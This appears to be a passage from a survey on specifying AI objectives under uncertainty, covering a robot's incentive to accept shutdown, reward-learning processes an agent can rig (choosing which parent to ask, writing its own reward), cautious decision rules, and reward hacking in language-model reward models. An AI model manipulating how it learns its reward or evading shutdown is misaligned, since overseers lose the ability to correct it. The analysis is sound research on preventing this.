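The reply depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the designer wrongly ruled out angles above 45° and the true θ is 80°. Evidence may then push the robot's beliefs towards 45°, the closest angle its prior allows. The robot would earn 0.819 instead of 1 and have no reason to accept a correction it considers impossible. A person's ability to override the robot is most useful in cases like this, but the robot's calculation leaves out that benefit.

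Benavoli and colleagues analyse the game with a robot that learns the person's utility from her choices. They prove that the robot always stays under her supervision if she is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, it does so only when it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility instead of relying on a single best estimate. In the example above, a robot that took the action to be worth 0.5 would expect no benefit from asking.

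They also think the robot should allow for incomplete preferences. A person may find two options impossible to compare, rather than equally good. If she has to choose anyway, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. She will then seem less rational than she is, which gives the robot less reason to defer. Developers of language models often collect preferences this way, asking people to choose the better of two answers with no option to say they can't compare the two.

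Their solution to the shutdown problem gives lexical priority to an instruction to shut down, rather than relying on uncertainty. The robot compares options by how well they do the task only if they follow the instruction equally well. The resulting utilities are non-Archimedean, because no amount of success at the task can make up for evading a shutdown.

This removes the incentive to weigh a shutdown against the task, but under uncertainty, strict priority can make the robot give up the task for a tiny reduction in risk. If one plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of missing a shutdown instruction and another has none, the robot must choose the second, even if that plan gets nothing else done. A designer could have the robot ignore differences in probability below some threshold, but would then have to choose the threshold.

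### When the agent can influence what it learns

Good's theorem assumes that the agent can't change the answer to a question by asking it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. In its example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. The banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, because success as a banker is easier.

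If both parents would give the same answer, the child learns that answer by asking either one. But if the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the average of the reward functions it expects to learn. Suppose both reward functions subtract 1 for asking the mother. The child would still ask her, for a total of 9 instead of 1, although asking the father scores 1 higher under both reward functions.

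They prove that this danger is general. A learning process is riggable exactly when relabelling its reward functions in some way would lead the agent to choose a policy that is certainly worse than another under every reward function.

An unriggable process can still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent receives 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a button that reverses the reward, so that it receives 1 if its side loses. Either way, it has a 50% chance of a reward for white winning and a 50% chance of a reward for black winning, so the average reward function doesn't change. But the agent should press the button, because it is much easier to lose on purpose than to win. To exclude this, Armstrong and colleagues require an uninfluenceable process, in which only facts about the environment determine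 the reward function.

One experiment compared two agents in a gridworld with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Collecting the right object earned 10 or 1, and each turn subtracted 0.1. The ordinary agent adopted the answer of the first parent it visited, and weighted the two reward functions equally if it visited neither. The other agent used a counterfactual rule, which defines the true reward as whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. The experiment scored both agents by the counterfactual rule.

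| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent expects | Ordinary agent truly earns | Counterfactual agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, but unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks over to ask the mother even though it already knows what she will say, because only her actual answer changes its reward function. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, since asking would leave it with the doctor reward. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and does badly when the mother would have disagreed.

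The counterfactual rule can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that must maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write the message itself. If it must instead maximise what someone would have written had nobody turned it on, then writing the message achieves nothing. But the designer has to define such rules precisely in advance, including what counts as "asking" or a "parent". If people can change the learning process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. The designer may therefore have to choose between a process she can still repair and one the agent can't manipulate.

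### Other exceptions

The theorem can also fail if choosing an act is evidence about the state of the world. In Newcomb's problem, a tester puts $1 million in a closed box if she predicts you will take only that box, and nothing if she predicts you will also take a second box containing $1,000. Suppose her predictions are 90% accurate. If you follow evidential decision theory, you evaluate an act by what you would expect on learning that you had chosen it, so you take only the closed box and expect $900,000. Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the closed box first. Whatever you saw, you would then take both boxes, which would be evidence that the closed one was empty. You expect only $101,000 if you look, so you refuse. Causal decision theories avoid this reasoning, because looking can't change what is in the box.

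In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's theorem may be false more generally. They think you should make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking at the answer first is rational only when it is a way to do this.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld raised a different exception, for priors that are only finitely additive. Under an ordinary prior, the probability that one of several separate possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities, even for an infinite numbered list. A finitely additive prior has to follow this rule only for finite lists, so a designer can treat every whole number as equally likely, with probability zero each.

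Suppose she does this for the weight on speed and, independently, for the weight on care. By symmetry, she gives care a 50% chance of having the larger weight. Committing to care is worth 1 if it does and −2 if it doesn't, for an average of −0.5, so she prefers to do nothing, which is worth 0. But if she learns that the weight on speed is 7, only seven possible weights on care are 7 or less, and together they have probability zero. She becomes certain that care matters more, and commits to it. She can predict now that the same would happen with any other number, so she should give up as much as 0.5 in value to avoid being told.

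The proof fails because her later beliefs don't average out to her present ones. She would give care a probability of 1 after any answer, but she gives it 0.5 now. A continuous prior with a density, like the robot's, is fully additive, so it doesn't have this problem.

Free information can also look harmful to someone whose beliefs or desires are imprecise. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't hold for such people under plausible existing decision theories. Suppose someone can pay 0.4 for a bet that yields 1 if a fair coin lands heads, an expected profit of 0.1. Before deciding, she can learn whether the coin's result matches that of a second coin, which may be biased to any degree. If they match, the chance that the first coin landed heads equals the second coin's chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If they don't match, the chance that the first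 coin landed heads could again be anything from 0 to 1. If she judges bets by the worst probability she considers possible, she will refuse this one after either answer and lose the expected 0.1 she could have had by not asking. She could avoid the loss by deciding in advance to take the bet and keeping to that decision, but it is controversial whether a rational person should be bound by her earlier plans.

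## Rules that guard against the worst case instead of averaging

Some people distrust averages over candidate objectives, even carefully calculated ones. The designer may have chosen her prior for convenience when another was just as defensible. The prior may leave out the true objective. And a specification that does well on average can still carry a small chance of disaster.

How much it matters to guard against the worst case depends on the job. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, compare a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, because a mistake could be catastrophic. The vacuuming robot needs much less caution.

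### Worst case, greatest regret and tail average

The simplest cautious rule is maximin, which scores each option by its value under whichever candidate is worst for it and picks the option with the highest score. Minimax regret scores each option by the greatest regret it could cause and picks the option with the lowest score. Both rules need only a set of candidates, without probabilities. A tail average uses the prior, but averages only over the fraction of candidates under which the option does worst, such as the worst 10%. In finance this is called conditional value at risk.

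For the speed-and-care robot with a uniform prior from 0° to 90°, all three rules choose specification 45°. Its greatest regret is 0.293, at 0° and 90°, and any other specification has greater regret at one of the ends because it is farther from it. Every candidate's best mix is worth 1, so value is 1 minus regret. Maximin therefore also chooses 45°, whose lowest value is 0.707. The worst 10% of candidates for 45° are those within 4.5° of either end, where its average value is 0.73, compared with 0.90 over all candidates.

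Now suppose the prior is uniform from 0° to 80°, but the designer still lists every angle up to 90° as possible. The best angle by the average is 40°, and it is the same by the tail average because that uses the same prior. Minimax regret over the full range still gives 45°. Under the new prior, choosing 45° instead of 40° lowers average earnings by only 0.0035 but reduces the greatest regret from 0.357 to 0.293.

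The rules' choices differ more on the flat edge, where speed and care add up to at most 1. With this prior, averaging again selects all speed, which earns nothing if only care matters. Maximin and minimax regret both select half of each, which never earns less than 0.5. No candidate reliably leads the robot to that mix, but the designer could tell the robot to maximise the smaller of x and y.

Alice's flight shows how maximin and minimax regret can come apart. Suppose an hour is worth between $0.10 and $4 to her.

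| Flight | Highest cost, dollars | Greatest regret, dollars | Highest cost, hours | Greatest regret, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours, $1 | 37.00 | 24.00 | 19 | 6 |
| 5 hours, $2 | 22.00 | 9.00 | 25 | 6 |
| 2 hours, $6 | 14.00 | 4.30 | 62 | 43 |
| 1 hour, $9 | 13.00 | 7.20 | 91 | 72 |

Measured in dollars, every flight costs the most when an hour of Alice's time is worth $4, so maximin selects the one-hour flight without accounting for the chance that her time is worth less. Minimax regret selects the two-hour flight, which costs her at most $4.30 more than the best choice.

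If we measure cost in hours, every flight's cost is highest when an hour is worth $0.10, so maximin switches to the nine-hour flight. Under minimax regret, the nine-hour and five-hour flights tie. These rules therefore need a common scale at least as much as averaging does. With averaging, changing the unit only moved the booking from the two-hour flight to the five-hour one.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

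Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, combines a posterior over objectives with a worst-case rule. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on dirt and grass, but when deployed it encounters lava, which she never thought about.

The robot first works out how it would behave in the training environment if it optimized the designer's written weights, w̃. The vector φ̃ gives the average amount of each feature, such as steps on dirt or grass, that it would collect by behaving this way. If the true weights are w, this behaviour is worth w·φ̃. The model makes the probability that the designer writes w̃ proportional to exp(β·w·φ̃), with a normalizing constant that depends on w. The parameter β measures how good she is at designing rewards.

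Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w)·exp(β·w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the functions she could have written. Without Z(w), a candidate could look likely just because it gives high rewards to everything. Calculating Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every alternative function. The researchers instead either sample a limited number of alternatives or treat the written function as if it were β demonstrations of good behaviour.

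Training includes no lava, so the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as the prior, whatever number the engineer wrote down. The robot can learn her preferences about grass from her function, but not her preferences about lava.

Finally, the planner samples weights from the posterior and picks the route with the highest worst-case value across those samples. Suppose the sampled weights on lava run from −1 to 1 and average 0, and that going round a single square of lava lowers the reward by 0.3. A robot that maximised the average would cross the lava, but this planner sends the robot round it because crossing could lower the reward by 1.

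Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried taking the lowest value across the sampled reward functions once for the whole route, and separately at each step. The per-step version is more pessimistic, since it can combine the worst parts of different samples, but it was much more robust. They suspect this is because each bad terrain needs a low reward from only one sample, which can differ between terrains, whereas the whole-route version needs a single sample that gives every bad terrain a low reward.

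In their experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often the robot ran into lava. In one simple version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain. In the other, it had two sensors that gave matching readings in training but different readings on lava. In two harder versions, the robot received 50 noisy numbers for each square, and the designer's rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She fitted a linear function to 1,000 examples in one of these versions, and in the other she trained a classifier and attached the rewards to its output.

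The robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided lava in the simple versions and did much better than a robot that took the written function literally. It also did well with the linear function. The classifier made the task much harder for both robots, because it was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

Unlike averaging, the method has to account for each candidate's zero point, because worst-case values depend on it. Suppose the designer of the speed-and-care robot subtracts from each candidate the value it gives to all speed. All speed is then worth 0 under every candidate, while any other mix is worth less than 0 under the 0° candidate, so maximin chooses all speed. If she subtracts the value of all care instead, maximin chooses all care. Minimax regret's choice doesn't change, because a regret is a difference between two values under the same candidate.

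Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compared several reference points. If the robot measures rewards relative to its starting position, it tends to stay still when it is very unsure. If it measures them relative to the features it would have collected in training, it tries to behave as it did there. A third option adjusts for the total reward available under each candidate. The training reference worked best, which they attribute to the training and test maps being similar. These adjustments set the zero points, but the prior over weights still determines the units.

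The robot is cautious about good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### Using regret to choose questions

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) uses minimax regret to choose which questions to ask the user about rewards. The user starts by giving a lower and an upper bound for each reward. If a policy's maximum regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any rewards within these bounds. This guarantee doesn't need a prior. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret to maximin because minimax regret penalizes a policy for a poor result only if another policy would have done better under the same rewards.

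Their program then asks questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?", with b halfway between the current bounds. To choose which reward to ask about, it multiplies the gap between each reward's bounds by how often the robot would collect that reward, both under the current policy and under the rival policy that causes its greatest regret.

In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the program needed fewer than 100 questions on average to reduce the greatest regret to zero. It found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions. By the end, the gaps still had 67.8% of their original total width, because many of the rewards made no difference to the best policy. A strategy that always halved the widest gap shrank the total to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a task about sharing resources between two servers, with 900 unknown rewards, regret fell almost to zero after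 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the rewards.

One weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose there are two candidate objectives.

| Plan | Value under candidate 1 | Value under candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 0 |

If only A and B are available, their greatest regrets are 3 and 2, so the rule picks B. If C is also available, the greatest regrets are 4 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C, so the rule picks A. The doomsday action had a similar effect on variance voting. Maximin and averaging don't have this problem if the scale stays fixed.

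### Balancing the average against the tail

Brown and colleagues think that pure averaging can be reckless and that pure worst-case planning can be absurdly timid, like a car that never merges onto a busy highway. They maximise

λ·(average value) + (1 − λ)·(tail average),

where λ is between 0 and 1. They use the tail average rather than the value at which the tail begins, since that value says nothing about how bad the results beyond it are and is much harder to optimise.

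This example uses the flat edge, with the prior from 0° to 80° and the worst 10% as the tail. When λ is 1, the robot makes only speed, for an average of 0.705 and a tail average of 0.242. When λ is 0, it makes 0.548 of speed and 0.452 of care, which lowers its average to 0.654 but raises its tail average to 0.559. As λ increases from 0, the share of speed rises slowly to 0.579, then jumps to 1 at λ = 0.865. So a designer who lowers λ slightly to get a little more caution may get no change or a very large one.

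Brown and colleagues tested the method on a model of a factory whose machines go through four stages of ageing. Doing nothing costs little on average, but the cost is uncertain, and its tail gets longer as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and used the worst 1% as the tail. The policy with the best average reward never replaced any parts, while the one with the best average in the tail always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the second and third. Policies between these two gave up a little average reward for a large improvement in the tail.

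In another test, the robot saw someone cross a grid on white squares and had to guess how bad the red squares were. The policy with the best tail average took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might be bad too and a detour would cross more of them. When the researchers measured value relative to the demonstrator, who had used only white squares, the most cautious policy avoided red completely. As with inverse reward design, the reference point determines which policy counts as cautious.

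*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movement in environments whose workings the robot doesn't know. The program scores the same trial runs under every sampled reward function and gives extra weight to the functions in the low-scoring tail. When demonstrations were few and ambiguous, it did better than other imitation methods, which tend to settle on a single reward function.

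### Cautious reward models

Recent work applies the same ideas to language models. A reward model may predict people's judgements of ordinary answers well, but training pushes the language model towards unusual answers, where those predictions may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common remedy, which is to replace the estimated reward r with

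r − λs,

where s measures how uncertain the estimate is and λ sets the degree of caution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a score of this form to pick the best of N answers.

Researchers estimate the uncertainty in different ways. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains a reward model to output a normal distribution for each answer instead of a single score and measures uncertainty by how much these distributions overlap. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a posterior over reward functions and takes a wide posterior as a sign that many functions fit the evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards for uncertainty in both the model and people's preferences.

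Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these rules from one formula. If the reward r for an answer is uncertain, they replace it with

−β·log E[exp(−r/β)],

where β is also the strength of the KL penalty in training. Suppose an answer's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The formula gives 0.95 when β is 10, 0.57 when β is 1 and 0.07 when β is 0.1. A large β therefore gives almost the average, and a small β gives almost the worst case. Keeping only the first two terms of an expansion gives the average minus the variance divided by 2β, which is 0.5 when β is 1.

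One can also plan against the worst true reward without estimating uncertainty for each answer. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains a policy to do well under the worst of the true rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy. In five test environments, this led to better worst-case rewards than an earlier method.

### When the candidates leave out the truth

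A cautious rule protects the designer only against candidates on her list. If the list stops at 80°, maximin and minimax regret both choose 40°, as the average does. If the truth is 90°, the robot earns 0.643, and the designer had no warning from any of the rules. The list can also omit the truth less obviously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that if the robot sees terrain only as red, green and blue values, there may be no linear function of those values that matches what the designer wants.

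Updating can also leave very little probability on the true θ, even when the prior included it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss the case where two sources of evidence are both confident but disagree. Suppose one source indicates that θ is about 10° and the other that it is about 80°, each with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5°. If we multiply the two likelihoods under a flat prior, we get a normal distribution centred on 45° with a standard deviation of only 3.5°. But 45° is 35° from both estimates, which is seven times the standard deviation of each source's error, so it is more likely that one of the sources is wrong.

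"Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources" suggests retreating to a broader distribution over reward functions and then maximising expected reward. The distribution should include trade-offs between the two sources, as well as candidates that take some weights from one source and some from the other. The paper's method looks for reward functions that would explain behaviour in between what the two sources recommend. However, a distribution broad enough to be safe may give little guidance on what to do, and every method the paper tested had to trade safety against guidance. On the quarter-disc, 45° would be a reasonable hedge anyway, but a robot that is sure of 45° has little reason to ask which source was wrong.

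### Every objective and its opposite

If the designer includes every possible reward function to avoid leaving anything out, no policy can guarantee a good result. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves this for agents whose observed rewards may be wrong in any way.

If the list contains a reward function R with values between 0 and 1, it also contains the opposite function, 1 − R. Over t steps, a policy's totals under the two functions always add up to t. Its regrets under the two therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst totals attainable under R, so at least one regret is at least half that gap. For the R with the largest gap, that gap is the greatest regret any policy can have, so every policy's greatest regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

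Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to learning from behaviour. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, so watching someone act removes nothing from the list. Whatever an agent does, its regret is at least half the maximum under some reward function that fits what it saw. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar result for the proportion of attainable value lost. For example, if the true reward comes from only one of two states, and the agent doesn't know which, the best it can do in the worst case is alternate between them and lose half the attainable value.

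Suppose the speed-and-care robot's true objective could lie at any angle from 0° to 360°, so that speed and care might each be harmful. Under maximin, the robot stands still, because any mix is worth less than 0 under some candidate. Under minimax regret, it makes 0.5 of each good, well inside the rim, and its greatest regret is 0.707, half of the 1.414 it could lose by making only speed. Under a uniform prior, all options tie with an average reward of zero.

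Averaging gives no guidance here either, so the theorem is not a special objection to worst-case rules. Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because they assumed no connection between observed and true rewards. They take it as a reason to specify that connection. A designer who uses a worst-case rule also has to specify it when she decides which candidates to list, and her choice can matter as much as a prior would.

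### Putting the caution into the prior or the utility function

Defenders of expected utility can reply that a worst-case rule is just averaging with a strange prior. *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions* (Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard theorem that the policy with the best worst case also has the best average under the least favourable prior. This is the prior that makes the best attainable average as low as possible.

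In an example from Eysenbach and colleagues, an agent picks a number from 0 to 20, and the cost is its squared distance from an unknown goal. The goal is equally likely to be 0 or any whole number from 11 to 20. Picking 14 gives the lowest average cost, and picking 10 gives the lowest worst-case cost. Eysenbach and colleagues give 16 and 11, but these don't match the costs they state. The least favourable prior puts half of the probability on 0 and half on 20, and under that prior 10 has the lowest average cost. Likewise, the speed-and-care robot's minimax choice of 45° is the best average choice for someone who thinks θ is equally likely to be 0° or 90°. Similarly, a tail average over the worst 10% equals the lowest average reward under any prior that makes no range of candidates more than ten times as probable as the original prior does.

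It's unclear why the designer should act on the least favourable prior if she doesn't believe it. If she thinks disasters are more likely than her own prior implies, she can change that prior. For instance, a robot that gives lava a 1% chance of reducing its reward by 100, and otherwise expects lava to have no effect on reward on average, will take a detour that reduces its reward by 0.3 without any special rule. The least favourable prior also depends on the available options, as plan C shows, whereas a belief about what is valuable shouldn't.

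She can also put the caution into the utility function. The formula of Hahami and colleagues ranks answers in the same order as the expected value of −exp(−r/β), a utility function with an upper bound. So this version of pessimism already maximises expected utility.

The reply is weaker for someone who can give only upper and lower bounds, because any prior she wrote down would be partly invented. Regan and Boutilier's guarantee would hold for her even without a prior.

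Changing the prior also can't reproduce every cautious choice. On the flat edge, a designer starting with the prior from 0° to 80° could move some probability to 90° to guard against the chance that only care matters. Once that probability passed about 10%, the choice with the highest average reward would switch from all speed to all care. No prior makes an even split strictly best on average, because the average reward is still a straight-line trade-off between speed and care. To get a mixture, she would have to change the utilities, for example by including diminishing returns.
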